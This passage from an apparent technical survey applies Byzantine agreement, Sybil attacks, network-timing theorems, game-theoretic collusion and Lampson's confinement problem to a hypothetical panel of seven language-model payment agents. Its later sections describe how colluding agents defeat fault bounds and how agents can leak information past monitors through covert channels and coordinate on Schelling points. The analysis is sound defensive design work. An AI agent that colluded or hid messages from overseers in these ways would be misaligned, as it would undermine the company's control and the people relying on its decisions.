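| Every agent linked to every other | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Circle, each agent linked to the two nearest on either side | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Circle, each agent linked to one neighbour on either side | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Six agents linked only to a coordinator | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The coordinator is a particular weakness because it can withhold messages even if they are signed. Without signatures, the network needs a connectivity of five to tolerate two Byzantine agents, so each of the seven agents can lack at most one of its six possible links.

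### Filters that discard extreme values

Methods that reach the connectivity limit usually require every agent to know the layout of the whole network, which *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) calls unrealistic for large networks. A simpler approach for numerical values has each agent look only at what its neighbours send. A well-known version is W-MSR ("weighted mean-subsequence-reduced"), which LeBlanc and colleagues analysed in 2013. In each round, an agent discards up to F of the values above its own, starting with the highest, and up to F of those below its own, starting with the lowest, where F is the fault bound. It then moves to a weighted average of its own value and the remaining values.

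Suppose the seven agents have to agree on how much of a disputed invoice the company owes. One agent's estimate is $100, and it receives $5, $97, $98, $101, $103 and $900. With F = 2, it discards the two highest values, $103 and $900, and the two lowest, $5 and $97. With equal weights, its new estimate is the average of $98, $100 and $101, or about $99.67. Anand and Pappas describe a simpler filter that always removes the f highest and f lowest values, whatever the agent's own value is. It would give the same answer here.

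The filter has removed two honest estimates along with the extreme ones, but this does little harm. If a Byzantine value survives, either the agent's own honest estimate is above it or the agent has discarded F higher values. At most F − 1 of those discarded values can come from other Byzantine agents, so at least one is honest. The same argument applies to low values, so every surviving value lies within the range of the honest ones.

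On a suitable network, the honest agents' values stay within a range set by their starting values and gradually approach a common value. *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (2022) defines this property as resilient asymptotic consensus. It is more useful when the honest agents start close together. An attacker can do little damage if their estimates initially range from $97 to $103, but may be able to pull the result almost anywhere between $0 and $50,000 if those are the lowest and highest estimates.

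High connectivity alone does not make a network suitable. Suppose eight agents are split evenly between two offices, and each is linked to its three office colleagues and to one agent in the other office, which gives the network a connectivity of four. If one office starts at $0, the other starts at $100 and F is 1, every agent sees a single value that differs from its own and discards it as extreme. The offices never agree, even though no agent is Byzantine. *Resilient Continuous-Time Consensus in Fractional Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) therefore describes connectivity as an inadequate measure for this type of algorithm.

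The measure that works is r-robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate, non-empty groups of its agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group. In the example, each agent has only one neighbour outside its office, so the network is at most 1-robust.

According to *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017), W-MSR works if the network is (2F + 1)-robust and no agent has more than F malicious neighbours. This condition is sufficient but not always necessary. When the whole network contains at most F malicious agents, the necessary and sufficient condition is (F + 1, F + 1)-robustness, which also takes into account how many agents in any two disjoint groups have enough neighbours outside their own group. Seven fully connected agents meet this second condition for F = 2, even though they are only 4-robust and the first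 condition requires 5-robustness.

"Malicious" has a narrower meaning here than "Byzantine". In *Maintaining Strong r-Robustness in Reconfigurable Multi-Robot Networks using Control Barrier Functions* (2024), for example, a malicious robot ignores the rule for updating its value but sends the same value to all its neighbours. This assumption rules out equivocation. It may be reasonable for robots that broadcast by radio, but not for agents that send private messages.

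*Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs* (2012) gives an exact condition for approximate consensus when Byzantine agents can equivocate. The condition must hold for every way of setting aside up to f agents as possibly Byzantine and choosing two disjoint, non-empty groups from the rest. In at least one of the groups, some agent must receive messages from at least f + 1 agents outside its group, not counting those set aside. For fully connected agents, this is equivalent to the 3f + 1 bound. With seven such agents and f = 2, setting two aside leaves five, so the smaller group has at most two members, each of whom hears from at least three agents outside it, and the condition holds. With six agents, the remaining four can be split into two pairs, where each agent hears from only two agents outside its pair, so the condition fails.

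Most agents exchange text, which they cannot sort or average. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* therefore has each agent score its neighbours' answers and discard up to F of the lowest-scoring ones, but only those that it scores below its own. The network needs to be only (F + 1)-robust, a condition that seven fully connected agents meet even for F = 3. However, the guarantee is weaker. Each agent scores every answer it keeps at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent, but the agents may not agree. An agent can also keep persuasive nonsense if its model scores it highly.

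### Identities that cost nothing

All these bounds depend on the number of agents, so an attacker can break them by registering many copies of one agent, which is called a Sybil attack. Software agents are cheap to copy. Suppose 1,000 honest agents register for an open panel. An attacker who adds 500 copies of one agent controls a third of the 1,500 members, just enough to violate the 3f + 1 bound. If each copy costs ten cents to register and run, the attack costs $50. Doubling the number of honest agents only raises the cost to $100.

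Signatures do not help, because each copy can have its own valid key. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) includes this case in its threat model as a swarm of individually valid identities under one adversary. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources adds that such identities can fake a reputation, for instance when three of them report good experiences with a fourth.

The company could require a payment or computing work for each identity. If the attacker's target is a single false invoice for $4,900, the 500 copies would have to cost more than $9.80 each to make the attack unprofitable. The 1,000 honest agents would then pay more than $9,800 in total to protect that one payment, and the attacker could reuse the identities on later invoices.

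Douceur showed that if each new agent has to solve a puzzle, an attacker with 500 times the resources of the weakest agent the company wants to admit can obtain 500 identities. If agents may register at different times, there is no limit, because one machine can solve the puzzle repeatedly. To keep the limit, all agents would have to solve the puzzle at the same time, which is hard to arrange for an open panel.

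Letting members vouch for newcomers does not solve the problem. If two vouchers are enough, the two Byzantine agents that the company was prepared to tolerate can admit as many more as they like. If honest members also test newcomers at different times, a single weak attacker can present a new identity to each pair of members, which gives it 500 identities in a system with 1,000 honest members. Douceur notes that if an attacker can hold g identities, a system that tolerates a fraction φ of faulty identities tolerates only a fraction φ/g of faulty participants. For g = 10, a tolerance of one third becomes one thirtieth.

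The alternative is certification. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes tying each agent to a verified legal entity, using a cryptographic proof designed to keep the details private. This makes false identities more expensive and provides someone to hold responsible. But if one verified company may register 500 agents, it still gets 500 votes. To prevent this, the protocol would have to count owners or limit agents per owner, and an attacker might still set up shell companies.

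Some systems rely on certification without their designers fully realising it. Douceur gives the example of a storage system that identified computers partly by their internet addresses, and so depended on the organisation that allocated the addresses. A change in how addresses were allocated could have weakened the system's security even if nobody changed the system itself. A company that starts all seven agents itself is in a better position, because it knows how many there are.

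### Fixed and changing sets of Byzantine agents

The simplest assumption is that the attacker chooses which agents to corrupt before the protocol starts. An adaptive adversary, as Abraham uses the term, chooses during the run. The difference matters when a system picks a small panel from a larger pool. Suppose it randomly selects seven agents from twenty, and three Byzantine agents are enough to break the panel's guarantee. If the attacker has already corrupted three of the twenty, the chance that all three are selected is (7 × 6 × 5)/(20 × 19 × 18), or about 3%. An attacker who can wait for the selection and then corrupt three of the chosen seven always succeeds.

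Protocols can withstand adaptive adversaries, but usually with a drawback, such as needing more rounds. The protocol in *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds, Expected O(n^2) Communication* takes ten rounds on average against a fixed set of Byzantine agents and sixteen against a powerful adaptive adversary. It tolerates the same number of Byzantine agents in both cases.

The fault bound usually covers every agent that is Byzantine at any point in the run. Dolev and Strong count a processor as correct only if it behaves correctly in every round. Suppose an attacker controls agents 1 and 2 in the first round, then releases them and takes over agents 3 and 4. At most two agents are Byzantine at once, but four are Byzantine over the whole run, so a guarantee for f = 2 no longer applies. In their signature protocol, a verdict signed by agents 1, 2 and 3 would appear to include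 an honest signature when it has none. Restarting a compromised agent does not fix this, especially if the attacker has kept a copy of its key.

For language-model agents, f must therefore cover every agent that hostile text might reach by the end of the run. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* treats agents that merely answer wrongly as only temporarily Byzantine, because later rounds may correct them.

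### A protocol that works and agents that follow it

The 3f + 1 theorem proves that a suitable protocol exists but, as Anand and Pappas stress, not that any given set of agents will reach agreement. If the company tells seven language-model agents to discuss an invoice until they agree, the theorem gives no guarantee, even if all seven are well-meaning. An agent that forgets to relay a message, or miscounts four supporters as five, has departed from the protocol and counts towards f.

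One solution is to have ordinary software run the protocol. The language model reads the invoice and gives a verdict, and the software signs the verdict, relays messages and counts votes. The model can no longer miscount, but it can still be wrong about the invoice. If all seven models make the same mistake, perhaps because they are the same model, the software will output a unanimous wrong answer.

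The theorem shows that some attack can defeat a system with too few honest agents, but a particular attacker may not find that attack. Anand and Pappas make this point about their filter, which kept working in tests beyond the 3f + 1 limit. The Byzantine agents in those tests pushed for extreme values, which the filter is designed to remove. A cleverer attacker could have proposed values within the honest range.

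## Theorems on network timing

Seven agents that sign their messages can agree despite three Byzantine members, as long as every message arrives within a known time limit. If a limit exists but is unknown, they can tolerate only two. If there is no limit and the agents make no random choices, they cannot be guaranteed to reach agreement when even one of them might crash.

### What an attacker may do to a message

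A timing model specifies how long an attacker who controls the network can delay messages between honest agents. In a synchronous network, the attacker cannot delay any message beyond a maximum, Δ, that the designer knows in advance. If Δ is ten seconds and agent B should have sent agent A a message at noon, A can conclude that B is faulty if nothing has arrived by ten seconds past noon. In an asynchronous network, the attacker can delay any message for any length of time and deliver messages in any order, but must eventually deliver each one. A then cannot conclude that B is faulty just because nothing has arrived, since the message may still be on its way.

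*Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) introduced two models between synchrony and asynchrony, and described them as games between a protocol designer and an adversary. In a synchronous network, the adversary names Δ, the maximum message delay, and the designer then writes a protocol for it. In the first partially synchronous model, the designer writes the protocol before the adversary names Δ, which could be a second or a week. In the second, the designer knows Δ, but the adversary picks a "global stabilization time" before which messages may arrive late or not at all. The agents never learn when that time has come.

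No real network stays stable forever, but the agents only need it to stay stable until they finish. Dwork and colleagues calculated how long that takes for each of their protocols. Seven agents that sign their messages need at most 32 rounds after the network stabilizes.

### Why one possible crash is enough

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement in an asynchronous network if even one agent may crash. In a deterministic protocol, an agent's state and the messages it receives fully determine what it does next. The result holds even though no agent is Byzantine and the network delivers every message correctly and exactly once. The agents have no synchronized clocks, so they cannot use timeouts, and they have no other way to tell a crashed agent from a very slow one.

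The proof assumes that a suitable protocol exists and shows how an attacker could keep the agents from ever deciding. In the payment example, the agents must refuse if all seven start with "refuse" and approve if all seven start with "approve". The group's state is "open" if both decisions are still possible, depending on the order in which messages arrive, and "settled" if only one is possible.

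1. At least one starting state is open. Begin with seven refusals and change them to approvals one agent at a time. If every starting state were settled, the outcome would flip at some point because of a single agent's verdict, say agent 4's. But agent 4 might crash before it sends anything. The other six could not then tell the two starting states apart and would have to make the same decision in both, so at least one of the two states was open after all.
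2. From an open state, the attacker can always deliver any given waiting message and still leave the group in an open state, although it may have to deliver some others first. Assume the opposite for some message to agent 4, so that delivering it settles the outcome whenever it happens. There must then be two states, one step apart, such that delivering the message in one leads to "refuse" and in the other to "approve".
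3. If the step between those two states belongs to another agent, say agent 5, it makes no difference whether agent 4 or agent 5 acts first. Both orders lead to the same state, which would have to be settled on "refuse" and on "approve" at once. This is impossible.
4. If the step belongs to agent 4 itself, the attacker can pause agent 4. The other six must decide without it, because it may have crashed. But when agent 4 resumes, its next steps could still lead to either outcome, including the one that contradicts their decision. This is impossible too, so the claim in step 2 holds.
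5. The attacker can therefore repeat step 2 forever. It takes the agents in turn and delivers the oldest message waiting for each. Every message arrives and every agent keeps working, but the group never decides.

No agent crashes in this endless run. The protocol must let six agents decide without the seventh in case it has crashed, and the attacker exploits this by slowing a healthy agent at the critical moments.

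Crashes that happen before the protocol starts are much easier to handle. Fischer and colleagues give a deterministic protocol that works in an asynchronous network if a majority of the agents, such as four out of seven, are running at the start and none of them stops later.

The attacker in the theorem's proof knows the state of every agent and chooses when each message arrives. Accidental delays are unlikely to follow such a precise pattern, so the theorem does not show how often an ordinary network would get stuck. In *Asynchronous Consensus and Broadcast Protocols* (1985), Bracha and Toueg instead assumed a "fair" scheduler, under which any message in a round has at least some fixed chance of being among those that the recipient waits for. Under this assumption, their protocols reach a decision with probability one, even though they make no random choices. A company could perhaps make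 a similar assumption if its network is merely unreliable, but not if an attacker controls one of its routers.

Even a fast network cannot guarantee agreement if the agents' processing times are unpredictable. A language model may take three seconds to process one invoice and three minutes to process another. *On the Minimal Synchronism Needed for Distributed Consensus*, by Dolev, Dwork and Stockmeyer, extended the impossibility result to such cases. As Dwork and colleagues summarize it, if even one agent may crash, agreement cannot be guaranteed when either message delay or the ratio between agents' speeds has no fixed limit.

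The survey *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus* lists four ways researchers have worked around the result: timing assumptions, random choices, failure detectors (components that report which agents seem to have crashed) and stronger synchronization. Timing assumptions and random choices are the oldest of these, and they provide different guarantees.

### Partial synchrony

Dwork and colleagues' protocols guarantee safety no matter how badly the network performs, and liveness once message delays stabilize. In the version for signed messages, the agents take turns as leader. With seven agents and f = 2, a turn works as follows.

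1. Each agent sends the leader a signed list of the verdicts it can accept.
2. The leader proposes a verdict that at least five agents accept, and attaches their signed lists as proof.
3. An agent that receives the proposal checks the proof, "locks" the verdict and sends an acknowledgement. While it holds the lock, it accepts no other verdict.
4. The leader decides once it has five acknowledgements.
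5. The agents tell one another about their locks. An agent gives up its lock only if it sees a valid lock on a different verdict from the same turn or a later one.

If a leader decides on "approve", at least three of the five agents that acknowledged are honest and have locked that verdict. A later leader would need five agents to accept "refuse", but at most four could. A delayed message can therefore waste a leader's turn but cannot create a conflicting decision. When Δ is unknown, the agents make each round slightly longer than the last, so that the rounds eventually exceed Δ.

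The citation for the 2007 Dijkstra Prize (DISC 2007) credits "Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony" with giving practitioners the right tool for building fault-tolerant systems. The best-known such system is probably PBFT (Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance), which Castro and Liskov published in 1999. One agent, the primary, proposes the order in which the group handles requests, and the others replace it if it appears to have failed. If the primary was only slow, replacing it delays the group but does not cause its members to disagree.

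PBFT needs a timing assumption only for liveness. Measurements by Castro and Liskov in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (2002) suggest that PBFT need not slow a system much. A file system with four or seven copies ran between 2% faster and 24% slower than ordinary versions without copies.

PBFT needs two exchanges of messages before anyone decides, again because a slow agent looks like a dead one. Harvard's *PBFT*, a page of course notes, explains this with seven servers. In the payment example, agent 1 is a Byzantine leader that proposes "approve" to agents 2 and 3 and "refuse" to agents 4 and 5. These four tell everyone what they received, but nobody hears from agent 6. It may have crashed, in which case agents 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7 have to decide without it and may choose "refuse". But agent 6 may instead be honest and able to receive messages but not send them,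 while agent 7 is Byzantine. Agents 1 and 7 then send it "approve", so it counts five approvals, from agents 1, 2, 3 and 7 and itself. If five were enough, it would approve the invoice while the others refused it. In PBFT, an agent that has seen five matching messages therefore announces this, and each agent decides only after receiving five such announcements.

PBFT also requires its participants to be deterministic, so that the same requests in the same order always produce the same results, but seven language models that read the same invoice may well give different verdicts. The company could still use PBFT to agree on a list of verdicts, which ordinary software would then count.

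Even then, an attacker who controls delays can influence the result. The agents cannot wait for more than five verdicts, because two agents may never answer. Suppose four honest agents want to approve an invoice, one honest agent wants to refuse it, and the two Byzantine agents vote to refuse. If all seven verdicts were on the list, approval would win by four to three. If the attacker delays two of the approvals, the list has two approvals and three refusals. The honest agents still agree on the same list, but the attacker has reversed their decision. This would not work if all five honest agents wanted to approve, since at least three of their verdicts would be on the list.

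### Agreement by coin flip

Randomness allows agents to agree in a fully asynchronous network. The protocol in Ben-Or's *Another Advantage of Free Choice* (1983) reaches a decision with probability one, although an endless run is still possible in principle. This holds even against an adversary who controls every message delivery and knows everything about the system, including past coin flips.

For seven agents, up to three of which may crash, each round works as follows.

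1. Each agent sends its verdict to everyone and waits until it has four verdicts.
2. If all four are the same, it nominates that verdict in a second message to everyone. Otherwise it sends a message with no nomination.
3. It waits for four of these second messages. If all four nominate a verdict, it decides on that verdict. If only some do, it adopts the verdict for the next round. If none do, it flips a coin to choose its next verdict.

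Two agents cannot nominate different verdicts in the same round, because each nomination needs four of the seven agents to send the same verdict and no agent sends two verdicts. If an agent decides, four agents have nominated the same verdict. Every other agent hears from four of the seven, so it receives at least one of those nominations. The remaining agents then adopt that verdict and decide in the next round.

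The coin flips defeat the attacker's schedule because the attacker cannot predict them. In any round, the chance that every coin lands on the side needed for all seven agents to agree is at least 1 in 128 (2⁷). The chance that they still disagree after 1,000 rounds is therefore at most (127/128)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.04%. With forty agents, the guaranteed minimum is only about one in a trillion per round. Ben-Or acknowledges that the expected number of rounds may grow exponentially with group size, but shows that it stays constant if the number of faulty agents is at most roughly the square root of the total.

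It is better to flip these coins with ordinary software than to rely on the random variation in a language model's answers, because an attacker who writes part of what the model reads may be able to predict or steer those answers.

Ben-Or's protocol requires n > 5f, where n is the number of agents and f is the number that are Byzantine, so a group of seven can tolerate only one Byzantine agent. Ben-Or did not know whether a better protocol was possible. Bracha and Toueg proved that no protocol can tolerate more than (n − 1)/3 Byzantine agents, or two in a group of seven. Fischer and colleagues cite a 1984 protocol by Bracha that reaches this limit.

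A company can also avoid both timing assumptions and randomness if it accepts a weaker guarantee. Bracha and Toueg describe a broadcast protocol for asynchronous networks in which all honest agents accept an honest sender's message. If the sender is Byzantine, the honest agents either all accept the same message or never accept any.

With seven agents and f = 2, each agent repeats the sender's message to everyone. An agent announces that it is ready once it has five matching repetitions, or three matching announcements from others. It accepts the message once it has five matching announcements. This protocol does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because the agents may wait forever if the sender is dishonest. Such a wait may be acceptable when the message is an instruction to pay.

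### Limits for seven agents

The table gives the largest number of faulty agents that a group of seven can tolerate when the group must reach consensus and each agent starts with its own verdict. In an asynchronous network where agents can make random choices, the honest agents decide with probability one.

| Network | Crashes only | Byzantine, without signatures | Byzantine, with signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
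| Synchronous | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Partially synchronous | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Asynchronous, no random choices | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asynchronous, with random choices | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The figures for the first three rows follow from a table by Dwork and colleagues, except the 3 for a synchronous network with signatures, which comes from the 2f + 1 requirement in *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds*. Dwork and colleagues' entry for that case allows any number of Byzantine agents, but it assumes that a designated sender has signed the starting values, which makes the problem closer to broadcast than to consensus. The last row combines the limits that Bracha and Toueg proved with the protocols of Ben-Or and Bracha.

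In a synchronous network of seven agents, a single survivor can safely decide alone, because the silence of the other six proves that they have crashed. Without a known limit on delay, silent agents may still be running normally on the other side of a broken link. If three agents could decide without the other four, the four could do the same and reach a different decision. Agents therefore need to hear from a majority, which reduces the number of tolerable crashes from six to three.

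Signatures raise the limit on how many Byzantine agents a protocol can tolerate when the network is synchronous, but not when it is only partially synchronous. For example, Decentralized Thoughts (2025) presents a version of PBFT in which every participant knows everyone's public key, and it still tolerates Byzantine faults in fewer than a third of participants.

Dwork and colleagues' proof shows why three Byzantine agents out of seven are too many. Suppose agents 1 and 2 start with "refuse", agents 6 and 7 start with "approve", and agents 3, 4 and 5 are Byzantine. The Byzantine agents act towards agents 1 and 2 as if their own starting value were "refuse", and towards agents 6 and 7 as if it were "approve". The attacker also delays all messages between the two honest pairs.

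Agents 1 and 2 hear nothing from agents 6 and 7, but have to decide without them because up to three agents may be faulty. They have to choose "refuse", because agents 6 and 7 may be honest and also want to refuse. By the same reasoning, agents 6 and 7 have to approve.

The Byzantine agents have signed every message they sent with their own keys and forged none. In a synchronous network, the honest pairs could compare the signed messages before the deadline and find the contradiction. In this setting, the pairs may have decided long before they can compare the messages.

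Signatures can help again if the network is synchronous and only the agents' speeds are uncertain, which may be closer to the situation of language-model agents on a company's own servers. Dwork and colleagues found that 2f + 1 agents are then enough to tolerate f faulty ones, so seven could withstand three. However, this holds only if a designated sender signs the starting values or if the requirement is weakened so that agents that all start with the same verdict must decide on it only when none of them is faulty.

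### A timeout in the payment system

Designers often deal with slow agents by setting a timeout and treating any agent that misses it as faulty. Dwork and colleagues rejected this approach for networks whose maximum delay is unknown. If the timeout is too short, all the agents could soon count as faulty. Because the definition of agreement places no conditions on what faulty agents decide, the guarantee would then still hold but would not apply to any agent.

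Late answers use up the fault bound well before that point. Assume, for illustration, that the company allows 60 seconds for each answer and that an honest agent misses this limit on one invoice in twenty, independently of the others. If none of the seven agents is Byzantine, the bound of two fails only when three or more are late, which happens on about 0.4% of invoices. With one Byzantine agent, it fails on about 3.3%. With two, a single late answer is enough to break the bound, which happens on 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, of invoices.

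A longer timeout would help. If each honest agent were late on only one invoice in a hundred, the figure with two Byzantine agents would fall to about 5%. But the assumption that agents are late independently is optimistic. All seven agents read the same invoice and may depend on the same provider, so one overloaded server could delay them all. An attacker may not need access to the network, since a supplier could submit a 400-page invoice that takes every honest agent several minutes to read.

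A protocol that relies on the timeout can lose safety before it loses liveness. In Dolev and Strong's signed broadcast, an agent that has accepted no verdict by the end of the last round uses the default, "refuse". Even if none of the seven agents is Byzantine, an attacker can delay every message to agent 2 until the last round is over. If the sender broadcasts "approve", agent 2 refuses the invoice and the others approve it. Every agent decides on time, so liveness holds, but safety fails because agents that followed the protocol reach opposite decisions.

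In a protocol such as PBFT, a network delay can break liveness, but it cannot make two honest agents disagree, however long it lasts. If the two Byzantine agents stay silent and the attacker cuts off agent 2, only four agents can communicate, one short of the five needed to decide on the invoice. Once agent 2's messages get through, the five honest agents can finish.

Designers can easily lose this protection by adding a deadline. For example, if agents must refuse any invoice they have not decided on within an hour, safety depends on timing again. One agent may receive the last message it needs a second before the deadline and approve the invoice, while another times out and refuses it.

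Regular recovery can have a similar effect. In their 2002 article, Castro and Liskov add a mechanism that periodically restores each copy of the system, even if nothing seems wrong with it. The system can then withstand any number of faults over its lifetime, provided that fewer than a third of the copies become faulty within a short period, possibly a few minutes. An attacker who delays the recoveries lengthens that period and gains time to compromise another copy. The mechanism can detect such attacks, but it needs assumptions that the basic protocol does not.

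## Theorems and arguments on collusion

A security guarantee with a fault bound already covers Byzantine agents that conspire, but it assumes that all the other agents follow the protocol even when they could profit from breaking it. If a supplier offers each of the seven payment agents a commission on approved invoices, all seven have a reason to deviate, and a fault bound of two doesn't protect against that.

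Game theorists have looked for protocols that make such deviations unprofitable. Information-flow researchers have asked whether a designer can stop colluding programs from communicating.

### Agents that deviate for profit

Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, considered services that no single party controls, such as a backup system in which thirty co-workers store files on one another's home computers. Each co-worker can gain by storing less than a fair share, so a designer cannot plausibly assume that only a few will deviate. The BAR model divides participants into Byzantine, altruistic and rational. Altruistic participants follow the protocol even at their own expense, while rational participants deviate if and only if this increases their net benefit, which the designer can calculate from a known utility function. Aiyer and colleagues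 built a protocol that works even if nobody is altruistic.

Such a protocol has to ensure that honesty never takes more resources than cheating. For example, a participant must sometimes either pass on a proposal or report that it did not arrive in time. A selfish participant could falsely report a timeout to save bandwidth, and the others would struggle to prove the lie. Aiyer and colleagues therefore made the timeout message as long as the longest possible proposal, so lying saves no bandwidth. If a participant withholds a message, the others stop communicating with it until the message arrives.

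The protocol needs 3f + 2 participants to tolerate f Byzantine members, one more than the classical minimum of 3f + 1. A participant whose proposal is late still wants the group to adopt it, while the others want to finish and get their turn. The protocol keeps the late participant out of the final steps, which requires one extra member to compensate. Tolerating two Byzantine members therefore takes eight agents instead of seven.

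Aiyer and colleagues assume that rational participants do not collude, and classify any that do as Byzantine. Their proof shows only that no participant can gain by deviating alone. Suppose two of the seven payment agents work for different departments and agree to approve each other's invoices without checking them. Neither would have gained by cheating alone, but because they collude, both count as Byzantine, which exceeds the bound of one.

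### Coalitions of a limited size

A year later, *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) replaced the ban on collusion with a limit on the size of coalitions. It starts from the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. A set of strategies is k-resilient if no coalition of up to k players can deviate together in a way that benefits any of its members. Because not even one member can benefit, the definition also covers a ringleader who has hijacked the other members' machines or pays them to cooperate.

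Some players may want things that the designer did not expect. On file-sharing networks, for instance, some people upload files although they seem to gain nothing by it. Abraham and colleagues therefore allow up to t further players to behave arbitrarily, whether out of malice, generosity or malfunction. A protocol is (k,t)-robust if, for every coalition C of up to k players and every member i of C,

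payoff to i if C follows the protocol ≥ payoff to i if C deviates

however C deviates and whatever the t arbitrary players do, provided that everyone else follows the protocol.

Suppose trusted software counts the seven agents' votes and pays an invoice if at least four approve it. A supplier submits a false invoice and promises that, if the company pays, each agent that approved it will get $100. If the company doesn't pay, each agent that approved the invoice loses $10 in fees. A group of up to three colluding agents would lose $10 each, but a group of four would gain $100 each, so the honest strategy of refusing the invoice is 3-resilient but not 4-resilient. If one other agent is broken and approves everything, three colluders are enough to get the invoice paid, so the honest strategy is (2,1)-robust but not (3,1)-robust.

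### Doing without the trusted counter

The vote-counting software in this example is what game theorists call a mediator, a trusted party that hears from every player and gives each one advice. The main theorem of 2006 is that if n > 3k + 3t, the agents can replace the mediator by exchanging messages among themselves and keep the same (k,t)-robustness. For seven agents, k + t can be at most 2, so the group can withstand two colluders, two agents that behave arbitrarily, or one of each.

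With no colluders, this is the usual 3f + 1 requirement. Colluders who only want money count as much as agents that may do anything. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) shows that the designer can relax this requirement only by making additional assumptions, and works out how much each one helps. The table applies these results to seven agents and gives the largest number of colluders, k, that the group can withstand.

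| Additional assumptions | Requirement | No arbitrary agents | One arbitrary agent | Two arbitrary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n > 3k + 3t | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Known payoffs and a punishment | n > 2k + 3t | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Broadcast | n > 2k + 2t | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Cryptography | n > k + 3t | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Cryptography and a trusted directory of public keys | n > k + t | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Broadcast here means a channel on which everyone receives the same message, so nobody can equivocate. In the last three rows, a colluder may still gain slightly by deviating, but the designer can make this gain as small as desired. According to Halpern's survey *Computer Science and Game Theory*, once colluders and arbitrary agents make up half the group, the running time in the rows with cryptography depends on the payoffs and on how small the designer wants this gain to be.

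According to the bottom row, seven agents can do without a mediator even if four collude and two behave arbitrarily, which leaves only one that follows the protocol. The theorem preserves only the robustness the system already has with a mediator, so it would not protect the company from the false invoice. Four bribed agents can outvote the other three even when the votes are counted perfectly. The company would have to change the payoffs, for example by raising the penalty or requiring more approvals.

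The lower bounds prove only that when a requirement fails, there is at least one game in which the agents cannot replace the mediator. The agents in a particular payment system might still be able to replace it.

### How a punishment works

The result in the second row of the table depends on a punishment, a way for the remaining players to leave every colluder worse off than if it had cooperated. Abraham and colleagues illustrate this with a shared secret. Suppose each of the seven agents holds one share of a supplier's sealed bid, and reading the bid takes all seven shares. Each agent gains $10 if everyone can read the bid, $15 if only it can, and nothing if the bid stays sealed. In a single simultaneous exchange, an agent would do best to withhold its own share and collect the other six.

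The solution is to spread the exchange over many rounds. In each round the agents exchange fresh shares, which encode the real bid with probability α and otherwise encode nothing. No agent can tell in advance whether a round is real. If any agent withholds a share, the others stop for good. Withholding then earns 15α dollars on average, compared with $10 for cooperating. With α = 1/2, withholding earns only $7.50 on average, so agents do better by cooperating. They then need two rounds on average to read the bid.

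The designer has to know the payoffs to make this calculation. If reading the bid alone were worth $30 to one agent, cheating would earn it $15 on average and the threat would fail. The designer could lower α to 1/4, but only after learning about the $30. For agents trained on large amounts of data, such a figure may be impossible to state with confidence.

The agents also must not know which round is the last, because no punishment can follow it. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern proved that when n is at most 3k + 3t, no protocol with a fixed maximum number of rounds works for every game of this kind. The agents therefore need a protocol that, like Ben-Or's coin-flipping protocol, could run forever but almost certainly won't.

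All the 2006 results assume a synchronous network, and those without cryptography also assume private links between the agents. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern concede that their protocols partly shift trust from the mediator to the directory of public keys. They suggest that people who want to cooperate over the internet may find a directory easier to trust than a mediator.

### Lampson's confinement problem

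These models assume that colluders can communicate without limit. A company could try to prevent this by controlling what each agent can send and to whom. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes the problem of letting a program use confidential data while ensuring it cannot pass the data on.

In Lampson's example, a customer gives confidential data to a service program and has to pay for the work, so the program's owner receives a copy of the bill. The owner must not receive the data, but if the program writes the bill, it can hide information in the exact amount.

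Suppose the payment company hires an outside service to check its accounts, and the monthly bill comes to about $412. If the company can verify the amount only to the nearest dollar, the service can choose among 100 values for the cents. Each bill can therefore leak log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits, and a year of bills can leak about 80. The company would probably never notice. Lampson observed that a customer who gets wrong results can at least use them as evidence, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign.

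Lampson called the bill a "legitimate" channel and used "covert" only for channels that nobody intended for communication at all. Later authors often use "covert channel" for both.

A simple remedy in this case is for the customer to calculate the bill and let the owner accept or reject it. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) compares this arrangement to modern procurement systems. The remedy fails if the billing program is a complicated trade secret that the customer can neither run nor check exactly. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and advised designers to reduce the capacity of those they could not remove.

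In *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, Metere (2026) accepts a similar limit for a system that filters agents' outgoing messages. An agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message. Metere therefore aims to keep the leak rate so low that stealing a password or a customer record becomes impractical.

### Why one bit may be enough

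If a customer cannot remove a channel, the owner can still learn at most the channel's capacity per message multiplied by the number of messages. Schroeder de Witt argues that a small leak does not guarantee small harm when the communicating programs are strategic.

Suppose the accounting service can leak at most one bit a month. Within that bound, a faulty program might reveal whether some digit in the accounts is odd, while a strategic agent could reveal whether the company will run out of cash before the end of the month, which would be useful to a competitor or supplier.

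The owner has to know which question the bit answers, but the service may not need to use any capacity to explain it, because two agents with similar knowledge may both see the cash question as the obvious one. Such a choice is called a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling. For example, two people who have to meet in a strange town without arranging a place might both go to the main railway station.

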